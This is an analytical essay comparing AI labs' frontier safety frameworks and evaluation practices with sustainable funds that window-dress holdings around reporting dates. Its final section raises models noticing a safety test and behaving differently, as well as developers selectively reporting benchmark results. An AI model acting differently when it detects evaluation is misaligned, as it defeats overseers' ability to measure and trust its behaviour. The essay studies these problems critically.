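Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each category has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and during development of a model that reaches Critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. According to The Decoder, OpenAI treats a capability as relevant only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible.

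Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also introduced Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. According to ConductAtlas, a site that follows changes in companies' terms, an internal governance body must approve a written safety case before Google DeepMind deploys a model broadly. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the new version, welcomes the added levels and a stricter security standard but criticises the thin section on governance and the continued reliance on internal judgment.

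At all three companies, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company that wants to release it. None of the companies commits in advance to a test score that would settle the question. Anthropic named its tests in advance until October 2024, when it switched to requiring an argument that a model is sufficiently far from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests change often. The change is sensible for a young science, but it means the developer picks the evidence after it has seen the model.

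### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework included a promise to pause development and deployment under certain conditions. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the original policy required a pause if Anthropic could not put the safeguards for the next level in place in time. The version in force from May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

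Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix. Anthropic will delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay, if necessary, to match its competitors when there is strong evidence that all those with such models can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If Anthropic and two rivals all had such models and one rival were careless, neither promise would apply, yet this is when people would most want a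 developer to have bound itself. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had added a clause that lets it change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI's requirements therefore apply until a rival's behaviour gives it grounds to loosen them, whereas Anthropic's strictest ones apply only when its rivals are far behind or behaving well.

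Critics have mostly objected that these texts do little to bind developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI's 2025 revision explains more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together, but "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

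Fortune (2025) reported that the same revision split safety experts, and that OpenAI had earlier said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. That limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so the change is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, arguing that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument unconvincing.

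The collective action argument has real force because a pause by one company would not stop the others. But every developer can make the same argument, and each one that continues because of it gives the others more reason to continue. Fund managers faced a milder version of this problem in 2021 and 2022, when a firm that classified its funds cautiously risked looking worse than competitors that did not.

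### A measurement of 1.97 and a threshold of 2

The research threshold is the one threshold that Anthropic can express as a number, and in 2026 its measurements came very close to it. One way to meet it is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. In this second case, it must also be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

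Doubling means two years' worth of progress in one. In the policy's example, computing and the efficiency of the methods each triple in a normal year, which is equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale. Two such years give an 81-fold increase, so the threshold is an 81-fold increase in one year.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered its models up to 15 July, concluded that the company had not met the threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the report said that Claude wrote a large majority of the code added to Anthropic's products and that this had made research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

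The unpublished version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, followed by the remark that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read that version, calculated from Anthropic's figures that one of its leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the policy's example, that corresponds to a 76-fold increase, short of the required 81-fold.

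The margin of error is far wider than that gap. METR separately estimated that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast in autumn 2026 as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). This calculation differs from the one that produced the 1.97, but it gives an idea of the precision available. Applied to the policy's example, the range gives an increase of between 17-fold and 729-fold.

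Informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the review and had not seen the unredacted report, concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

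The policy does not say what to do when an estimate is too imprecise to fall clearly on one side of a threshold. Until October 2024 it was stricter, and Anthropic's tests were supposed to leave a safety buffer, so that a model would stay below the threshold even after a sixfold increase in effective computing. Almost any buffer would have put the estimate of 1.97 above the threshold. Anthropic removed the sixfold figure because the science was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be.

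Three months later Anthropic changed its answer. Zinner compared successive versions of the prospectus for the company's planned share sale. The 2 November version said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. The 10 November version said that Anthropic had determined it was met, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. The report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, said that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the report covers a single model and the prospectus relies on a forecast. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

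Where Anthropic made the disclosure may matter, because a company can be liable to investors for a misleading prospectus. That gives it a strong reason to disclose anything that might later look like a concealed risk. Anthropic's determination could reflect the kind of legal caution behind the Article 9 downgrades as well as new evidence.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything, because its plans for that stage consist of security work, monitoring and reporting. Soon afterwards, however, the company went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause concerns release only. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*,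 where he still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and asks for legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

### Rules that changed when a model came near

A developer rewording a threshold as its models approach it is the nearest equivalent to a fund manager redefining "sustainable". Several of Anthropic's changes came at times convenient for the company. Outsiders can date each change because Anthropic publishes a changelog and, for most versions, a marked-up comparison with the previous text.

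In its first year under the policy, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) lists the lapse in its public log and says the longer interval avoids rushed, lower-quality testing.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third tier of safeguards so that it no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied that tier for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, so the few employees capable of theft added little risk.

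The clearest case dates from February 2026, when Anthropic's policy had a lower research threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy two weeks later, and the current policy does not include the entry-level threshold. The remaining research threshold would be crossed by a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff, or by a dramatic acceleration of progress. Anthropic now says that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

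Anthropic gained less from this than the timing suggests. The old threshold required a written report explaining the risks of a model pursuing its own goals and how the company had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised such reports for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold. It published the one for Opus 4.6 on the same day, without formally conceding that the model had crossed the threshold.

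Two more revisions made the research threshold harder to meet, or at least made clear that it should be read strictly. In April 2026, Anthropic specified that the pace of AI progress had to double, not the productivity of researchers. Doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress, so this is the higher bar. In July, a week before the cut-off date for the August report, it added that the threshold would not be met if progress were constant or slowing, even if AI had made progress dramatically faster than it would have been otherwise. Anthropic said the threshold was meant to capture the onset of AI rapidly improving itself and had "proven difficult to operationalize". The July change probably did not decide the August result, since progress was speeding up.

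Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that the new wording describes a reasonable main scenario, but worries that it considers only models that substitute for scarce experts. Mowshowitz expects developers to change or ignore a threshold when a seemingly harmless model crosses it, and to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold even when it technically has not. The February episode fits both predictions.

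Anthropic's changes to the wording of its thresholds are weaker evidence of gaming than the fund upgrades that followed SFDR, because the company gave a plausible reason for each change and later declared the reworded threshold met. Still, the thresholds have not worked as commitments fixed in advance, since Anthropic kept changing the wording while models approached them.

### What outsiders could check

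Investors in Article 8 funds had no independent body reading the manager's internal files. Anthropic has given METR considerably more access than that, on terms that have varied. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, though METR agreed with the conclusion.

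Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, that Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. They say that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could test its reasoning more easily than its facts.

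METR's November assessment went deeper, with extensive private data and permission to say publicly whether Anthropic had redacted anything. It found that the August report understated the acceleration, which no outsider could have learned from the public version. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. According to Zinner, the missing material includes forecasts for future models. Anthropic based its decision five days later on that kind of evidence, so the public cannot test the decision.

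Outside review of a risk assessment also does not guarantee that the promised safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for contractors for eleven months. Anthropic itself disclosed the lapse in the August report. Its policy allows departures from the safeguards it describes if the company tracks and reports the noteworthy ones.

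### What the EU Code and SB 53 add

According to GovAI, the companies' frameworks were a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. Lawmakers largely made a voluntary practice mandatory and left developers to set the thresholds.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. For each serious risk they identify, signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that their current model has not reached. A developer whose model reaches the highest tier must therefore add a higher one, but the Code does not set the level of any tier.

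The Code restores part of what the companies' own revisions removed. A signatory may develop or release a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, and there is no general exemption for cases in which rivals are less careful. That is close to the unilateral commitment Anthropic dropped in February 2026, although each signatory writes its own criteria for "acceptable". Signatories must also assess the risk of harmful manipulation, so OpenAI has to examine something close to the persuasion category it stopped tracking. The Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying rules since August 2026.

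California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow the framework they publish. The framework must explain how they define the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. The statement "Not yet by a factor of 2" would probably be allowed, because it was literally true of Anthropic's central estimate.

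The duty to follow a framework is the main advance on SFDR, which mostly required explanations. But the duty covers only the framework a developer publishes under the law, which may not be its best-known safety policy. Anthropic says it deals with SB 53's specific definitions in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) has published a Frontier Governance Framework for the California law and the EU Code, while its Preparedness Framework still includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. Developers can also change the framework that binds them. If Anthropic rewrote its compliance document as thoroughly as it rewrote its policy in February 2026, SB 53 would require it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but would not require anyone to approve the change.

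## Sustainable funds that changed their holdings around reporting dates

A fund manager who buys greener shares for a few days leaves much less of a trace than Anthropic did when it reworded its research threshold and published the new text and a changelog. A US fund publishes its return every trading day, but it discloses its holdings only as of each quarter-end, up to 60 days later. The manager therefore has a reason to earn a good return on about 250 days a year, but also has a reason to look sustainable on only the four days when holdings are recorded for disclosure.

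Those four days mattered to funds because of Morningstar's globe ratings. The firm launched the ratings in March 2016 and bases them on sustainability scores for the companies in each portfolio. It takes the holdings mainly from regulatory filings and lists that managers volunteer, and ranks each fund within its category. The top 10% get five globes, the next 22.5% four, the middle 35% three, the next 22.5% two and the bottom 10% one, according to Parise and Rubin's *Green Window Dressing*, which circulated as a draft from 2023 and appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in December 2025. The line between four and five globes works like a pass mark. Relative to their size, sustainable funds just below it took in about 0.8 percentage points less new money the next month than funds just above it.

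### What daily returns reveal

Parise and Rubin studied 223 actively managed US share funds from March 2016 to December 2022 that Morningstar classed as sustainable or that had a word such as "green" or "ESG" in their names. The researchers could not see the portfolios between reports, so they inferred them from how the funds' returns moved. Oil companies and software companies earn different returns on the same day, so a fund's return is some evidence of which of them it holds.

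Their measure is the ESG beta, which shows how strongly a fund's return moves with an index of sustainable companies after allowing for the market as a whole. For each fund and quarter they fitted this equation to daily returns:

fund return = constant + (market beta × market return) + (ESG beta × ESG index return) + error

In the second month of the quarter, which served as a baseline, the average fund had an estimated market beta of 0.72 and an ESG beta of 0.16. In the ten trading days before the reporting date, the ESG beta rose by 0.12 and the market beta fell by 0.11. In the ten trading days just after it, the ESG beta dropped back to within about 0.02 of the baseline.

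If the market rises by 1% in a day and the ESG index by 1.5%, the average fund gains 0.96% in its baseline month and 1.03% just before it reports. If both indices rise by 1%, the gains are 0.88% and 0.89%, too close to distinguish. The method can therefore detect a change in holdings only from days when the returns of sustainable companies and the wider market diverge.

The percentage increase depends on the baseline. In *How Mutual Funds Game ESG Disclosure*, a summary of the published article, Parise and Rubin describe the rise of 0.12 as almost a 50% increase. Against the draft's baseline of 0.16, it would be about 75%. In the first version, from 2023, they compared the days before the report with the days after and found a 31% difference. The baseline is small and hard to estimate, so the percentages are less reliable than the 0.12 figure.

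Parise and Rubin calculate that the change corresponds to the average fund moving between 2.1% and 3.6% of its portfolio into highly rated companies. A reconstruction of the funds' likely trades gave 1%. For every 100 dollars invested, that is one to four dollars, far less than the 20 euros that the invented manager of Sustainable Europe put into railway shares for two days. Some funds presumably did much more and others nothing.

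The average covers 4,063 reports, but they fall in only 28 quarters, and an unusual week in the market affects all the funds at once. In a test that allows for this, the chance of seeing so large a rise if no fund had changed anything is 1.5%. When the researchers more cautiously treat each quarter as a single observation, the result is significant only at the 10% level, though it becomes stronger when they limit extreme values.

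### Random dates, earlier years and unpublished months

If managers were changing their holdings to improve their ratings, the rise should disappear when the ratings give them no reason to do so. Parise and Rubin assigned the same funds 5,000 random reporting dates and found a change of -0.007. For sustainable funds between January 2010 and February 2016, before the globe ratings existed, the change was 0.005. Both changes are effectively zero.

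Parise and Rubin also tested sustainable index funds, whose managers copy a published list and have little freedom to trade. The change there was 0.057, almost half the main effect of 0.12. The margin of error includes both zero and 0.12, so this test rules out much less than the other two. Leaving out the last quarter of each year raised the main estimate from 0.12 to 0.19, which implies that ESG betas did not rise before year-end reports. Parise and Rubin suspect that managers care more about tax at year-end.

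The most persuasive test compares month-ends when funds had to publish their holdings with month-ends when they could choose. Many funds voluntarily give their month-end holdings to data firms, and raters use them. When a fund had to publish, its ESG beta rose by 0.11 in the last ten days of the month, compared with the ten days before that. The rise was also about 0.11 when the fund chose to publish, but only 0.03, within the margin of error, when it published nothing. This is not a clean experiment, because managers choose which months to publish and some may do so only when the portfolio happens to look good. Still, the rise was linked to publication rather than to the end of the month itself.

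This result also helps explain why Muñoz, Ortiz and Vicente (2022) found no window dressing. They compared the month-end holdings that funds disclosed voluntarily with their compulsory quarter-end holdings and saw little difference. Parise and Rubin argue that managers had window-dressed both sets of holdings.

### What the practice cost and what it earned

Parise and Rubin also compared each fund's actual return with the return from holding its reported portfolio without trading. If the manager kept those shares, the two should match, apart from the effects of cash and costs. In the ten days before the report, the funds lagged the portfolio they were about to report by 0.013 percentage points a day, which is consistent with the cost of buying in a hurry. In the ten days afterwards, they beat it by 0.012 points a day, or about 0.25 points if the lead lasted a month. The ESG beta of their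 actual returns over those later ten days was 0.12, compared with 0.17 for the portfolio they had just reported.

The funds' extra return came from holding more of the general market, not from skill. The general market did better than sustainable shares in those years, and the extra return disappears after adjusting for market exposure. Buying the greener shares and selling them again cost about 0.03% of a fund's value a quarter, slightly less than an average day's return.

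Share prices are consistent with this pattern. Sustainable companies' shares had an abnormal return of 0.20% in the three days before quarter-end, then lost the gain. Other investors also report at quarter-end, so funds with a sustainability label may account for only part of the movement.

The benefit to funds' ratings is less clear. Funds whose ESG beta rose by one standard deviation more than others' before a report were 2.1 percentage points more likely to have five globes, the top rating, two months later. The estimate is 1.5 points when each fund is compared only with itself in other quarters. In their summary, Parise and Rubin compare the 2.1 points with the 10% of funds that receive the top rating, which makes it look like an increase of a fifth.

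But that 10% is Morningstar's rule for all the funds in a category. In the draft's sample of sustainable funds, 1,151 of 2,656 ratings, or 43%, were five globes, so the relative gain is closer to a twentieth. One standard deviation is also a large change. Judging by the draft's margins of error, it is about 1.5, some twelve times the average rise of 0.12. Much of that spread must be estimation noise, which probably makes the link with ratings look weaker than it is. The draft supports the claim that dressing helps funds earn globes, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

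### Why institutional money attracted more of it

Parise and Rubin found less window dressing among funds for small investors, where one might expect more. They called a fund a window dresser if its rise in ESG beta was in the top tenth, so 10% of funds qualify by definition. Funds that got at least half their money from private individuals were 1.7 percentage points less likely to qualify than funds serving mainly institutions, and 4.4 points less likely after adjusting for fees, performance and size.

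Parise and Rubin's explanation is that many institutions face two demands. A pension fund may have promised its members to invest responsibly, while its board judges it on returns. A fund with five globes and a return close to the market's meets both demands, and the pension fund doesn't have to ask how it does so. Parise and Rubin call this "delegated window dressing". Private investors in sustainable funds seem more willing to accept a lower return, so the managers of funds sold to them can hold sustainable shares all quarter.

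The evidence on flows is weaker than the summary suggests. A rise of one standard deviation in ESG beta before a report was associated with extra inflows over the next three months of 0.71% of assets in institutional funds and 0.53% in retail funds. Only the institutional figure is statistically significant, but the margins of error overlap so much that the two effects may well be the same.

Parise and Rubin also can't tell why an institution chose a fund. The institution may have trusted the fund's globe rating. Dumitrescu and colleagues found that institutions are better than individuals at recognising real ESG funds, which makes an honest mistake a little less likely. If that is right, some institutions knew what they were buying, and a better label would not have changed their minds.

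### The launch of the globes as an experiment

In *Do Sustainability Ratings Induce ESG Window-Dressing by Mutual Funds?*, Chen, Chen and You study the effect of Morningstar's sustainability rating, which launched in March 2016. The rating gave funds more to gain from reporting a green portfolio, so any window dressing should have increased after the launch. The researchers followed about 3,000 active US funds from 2011 to 2022. For each quarter, they estimated one ESG beta from the fund's actual returns and another from the returns its reported portfolio would have earned over the same days. If the reported portfolio's beta is 0.10 and the beta of the actual returns is 0.04, the gap is 0.06.

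The average gap between reported and actual ESG exposure rose by 0.008 after the launch. Chen and colleagues use a different ESG index from Parise and Rubin, so the two sets of betas are not comparable. It is more useful to compare the gap with the rise in the funds' actual ESG exposure over the same period. The gap grew by about 15% of that rise, so reported portfolios showed an increase of about 115 units for every 100 units of real increase. Most of the reported increase was therefore real, which is a better record than "window dressing" suggests, although general enthusiasm for ESG investing may have caused much of the real increase.

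Funds close to the line between four and five globes, where a pass mark ought to have its strongest effect, had a gap 0.029 wider than other funds, about a third of a standard deviation. The rating firm MSCI launched its own fund ratings in the same month, but only for paying subscribers. The gap fell when measured with MSCI's company scores. When Morningstar introduced a low-carbon label in April 2018, a similar gap opened for exposure to fossil fuel companies, again equal to about 15% of the real change.

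The MSCI result fits poorly with delegated window dressing. MSCI's subscribers are mostly institutions, so if managers were window dressing for institutions, some should have tried to improve their MSCI scores. Chen and colleagues think that managers were trying to attract private investors, who could see the globes for free. Both explanations could be true if institutions also judge funds by the globes because everyone else does, but neither study tests this.

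Chen and colleagues criticise Parise and Rubin's method because it compares different days. Managers may take more risk at the start of a quarter for reasons unrelated to sustainability, and that alone could lower the ESG beta after a report. The comparison of actual and reported portfolios over the same ten days partly answers this. Chen and colleagues also object that Parise and Rubin ignored the years before the ratings, but the later draft includes those years. Chen and colleagues' own design has a weakness too, because the ratings' launch affected every fund at once and left no unaffected group for comparison.

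### What returns cannot prove

None of these studies observes a trade. *Inferring Mutual Fund Intra-Quarter Trading* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, by working out which shares a fund probably bought and when. In its example, a fund has all its money in company A on 31 March and moves half into company B on 10 May. Until then, its return matches A's. Afterwards, on a day when A gains 1% and B gains 2%, the fund gains 1.5%. The half-point difference from A's return shows the date and size of the switch.

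A real fund holds dozens of companies, so many different sets of trades fit the same returns. An and colleagues checked their method against records of actual trades. It matched more than half of the weekly trades in the first and last weeks of a quarter, compared with about 8% for guessing. They found that active funds bought highly rated shares and sold poorly rated ones in the week before quarter-end, then quickly reversed those trades. The difference was 1.2% of the funds' trading in the week around quarter-end, and it was largest near the boundaries between one and two globes and between four and five. Unlike Parise and Rubin, they found no such pattern at other month-ends, but only about a fifth of the funds in their sample regularly reported monthly.

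Each team fairly criticizes the other's method. An and colleagues point out that an index of sustainable companies moves almost in step with the market, and that a beta estimated over a few days is very noisy. Parise and Rubin reply that reconstructed trades depend on assumptions about how managers behave, and miss any company that a fund buys and sells between two reports. They repeated their test with an index based on carbon emissions, which has little connection with the market, and found that exposure to heavy emitters also fell before reports, though only slightly.

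The studies agree on the direction of the changes in holdings but not on which funds make them. An and colleagues find more window dressing among funds that have performed well, Chen and colleagues find more among funds that have performed badly, and Parise and Rubin find more among both the best and worst performers. The results are less independent than they seem, because all three teams used the same public returns and quarterly reports.

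These methods cannot show that a particular manager dressed a portfolio. They estimate three numbers from only ten daily returns, so the error for one fund in one quarter is much larger than the average effect. Similarly, the estimate by Andrikogiannopoulou and colleagues that 15% of funds dress is better evidence of how common the practice is than of which funds do it. The methods also cannot establish intent. A manager might tidy up a portfolio before every report without thinking of globe ratings, although that habit would not explain why the pattern began only after March 2016.

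### Monthly reports, adopted and then withdrawn

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already has better data than the researchers. Through Form N-PORT, which it adopted in 2016, it collects a list of each fund's holdings at every month-end, including the eight lists a year that it does not publish. If a manager bought a holding on 25 March and sold it by 14 April, the SEC would see the change by comparing the March and April lists.

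In August 2024 the SEC voted to publish funds' holdings for every month of the year, each with a 60-day delay, and to make funds file within 30 days of the month's end. The aim was to give its staff and investors more timely information about portfolios in general, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Staff Publishes Additional Names Rule FAQs, SEC Proposes N-PORT Amendments* (2026). Many in the industry objected that outsiders could use the published holdings to trade ahead of the funds. The change was due to take effect on 17 November 2025 (GRIP, *SEC adopts reporting enhancements for registered investment companies*), but in April 2025 the SEC postponed it after industry feedback and a presidential memorandum (Alston & Bird, 2026).

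On 18 February 2026 the SEC proposed returning to quarterly publication of holdings and allowing 45 days for filing. It said this would restore a frequency that had applied for over two decades and reduce the risk of outsiders exploiting the lists. The proposal would also drop a requirement, not yet in effect, for funds to mark which holdings count towards the 80% that the Names Rule demands of funds with certain names. The comment period ended on 24 April, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Form N-PORT Reporting and Extends the Compliance Dates* (2026). Simpson Thacher's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Form N-PORT and Extends Compliance Dates* (2026) still described the change as a proposal in May, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December.

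Monthly publication might not have helped much anyway, because the funds that already volunteered monthly lists seem to have changed their holdings around those dates too, and just as much. It would at least have made the practice more expensive. At Parise and Rubin's estimate of 0.03% each time, doing this twelve times a year would cost a fund about 0.37% of its assets instead of 0.12%, and would leave fewer days to hold anything else. Some managers would stop at that cost, and others would find it easier to keep their sustainable holdings all year.

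Parise and Rubin blame the practice on reports being both infrequent and predictable, and the 2024 rule would have changed only their frequency. If the SEC published each fund's holdings for a date it picked afterwards, managers would have to hold sustainable assets all the time to be sure of looking green. Rating firms could also check each fund's daily returns against its reported portfolio, without waiting for the SEC. This check is too noisy to prove anything from a single quarter, but it would be hard to justify giving five globes to a fund whose returns fail to match its reported holdings quarter after quarter.

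## AI safety tests when results are selected or the model notices the test

A fund manager can make a fund look greener on the reporting date by changing its portfolio for a few days. An AI safety score can be just as poor a guide to a model's behaviour in ordinary use, either because the developer published only the best of several results or because the model detected the test and behaved differently. A developer that selects its results knows what it left out, but it may have no idea how a model that detects tests would otherwise have behaved.

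### 27 private variants and one public score

The best-documented case of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popularity rather than safety. Visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and pick the one they prefer. The site turns these votes into chess-style ratings. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) notes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that billions of dollars of investment now depend on these scores.

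*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena had an undisclosed policy of letting a small group of preferred companies test several models privately and submit only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In the most extreme case, one company tested 27 private variants before a public release, according to the paper's conference version.

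The site's ranking method assumes an unbiased sample of scores, and a company that discards its weaker results breaks that assumption. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten variants raised a company's best score by about 100 points. On a chess-style scale, a model that is 100 points ahead wins about 64% of its contests. The researchers also entered several private variants on the real site and found that even a few produced large gains. They concluded that a company can gain from multiple entries even when the models are identical or nearly so.

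The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a 100-point gain from picking the best of ten variants implies that their scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points. If ten identical models each had 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, each score would have a standard error of about 6 points, and the best would gain only about 10 points from luck. With 300 votes each, it would gain about 30. Most of a 100-point gain therefore has to come from real differences in how much voters like the variants. This is closer to Goodhart's law than to cheating, because a company choosing among 27 variants is selecting for whatever pleases the site's visitors.

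LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It promised improvements but disputed several of the paper's facts. For example, the paper had put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard, while LMArena said its official statistics for 27 April 2025 showed 40.9%. This weakens the claim that the system mainly favours companies that keep their models closed, but it doesn't affect whether a company gains by submitting the best of many scores.

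Developers can also change the test. In a case Reiter (2025) describes, OpenAI reported much higher scores for its o1 model on a programming benchmark than an outsider, Alejandro Cuadron, got when he ran the benchmark. OpenAI had altered the benchmark in a way that Reiter thinks is perhaps defensible, but that made comparison with other systems meaningless.

### Five attempts at a pass mark of 1 in 1,000

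Selection matters more for a safety label than for a ranking, because a label has a pass mark and a developer needs to clear it only once. Suppose a chatbot earns a label if it breaks the test's rules at most once in 1,000 prompts. The chatbot's true violation rate is 0.15%, half as high again as the limit, so it should fail. The number of violations in a test follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of exactly k violations is:

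P(k) = C(1000, k) × 0.0015^k × 0.9985^(1000 − k)

Here C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose which k prompts go wrong. The chatbot passes with zero violations or one:

P(0) = 0.9985^1000 ≈ 0.223

P(1) = 1000 × 0.0015 × 0.9985^999 ≈ 0.335

The two probabilities add up to 0.558, so a chatbot that should fail passes about 56% of the time. If the developer may run the test five times with fresh prompts and report the best result, the chatbot misses the label only if it fails all five. The chance of that is 0.442^5, or about 0.017, so it gets the label about 98% of the time.

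A limit on retests helps only if it is very tight, since the chance of passing is already 80% with two attempts and 91% with three. It works much better to allow all five attempts and pass the chatbot only if it has at most 5 violations across all 5,000 prompts. A single test of 10,000 prompts, with at most 10 violations allowed, is better still. The table gives the chance of passing under each rule.

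| True violation rate | One test of 1,000 | Best of five tests | Five tests added up | One test of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 91% | over 99.9% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.10% | 74% | 99.9% | 62% | 58% |
| 0.15% | 56% | 98% | 24% | 12% |
| 0.30% | 20% | 67% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

If a developer reports only the best of five tests, a chatbot with three times the permitted rate has a two-in-three chance of earning a label. But a developer might ask for a retest in good faith. The table shows that a chatbot with half the permitted rate fails a single test of 1,000 prompts 9% of the time, through bad luck. A larger sample makes this chatbot less likely to fail and the worse one more likely to. It does little for a chatbot exactly at the limit, which fails about four times in ten even with 10,000 prompts.

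The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent. If the tester reused the same prompts and the model answered them in much the same way, repeating the test would help the developer little, although the developer could then train the model on those prompts. If the developer changes the model between attempts, a later pass may reflect real improvement or luck, and the tester can't tell which from the score. Adding up results also works only if the tester knows about every attempt. A developer that runs its own tests can choose which ones to report, whereas a fund manager cannot hide a quarter in which the portfolio looked bad, because the law fixes the reporting dates.

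### Who controls the published results

Newer evidence shows how much control developers have over what outsiders see, though it does not show that any of them hid a bad safety result. For its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on background from its own earlier work. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own. Cherry-picking is harder with 212 scores than with five, but a company can still leave scores out of a long list.

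METR's evaluation of the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, appeared in Anthropic's system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. METR (2026) drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this arrangement and took no payment. Its observations dated from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and concerned an early snapshot of the model. If a developer keeps training a model after such a test, the result applies less well to the released version.

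Some testers said they were getting far less time with models before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A tester with two weeks may not be able to repeat a surprising result, which leaves the developer's own figures as the main evidence.

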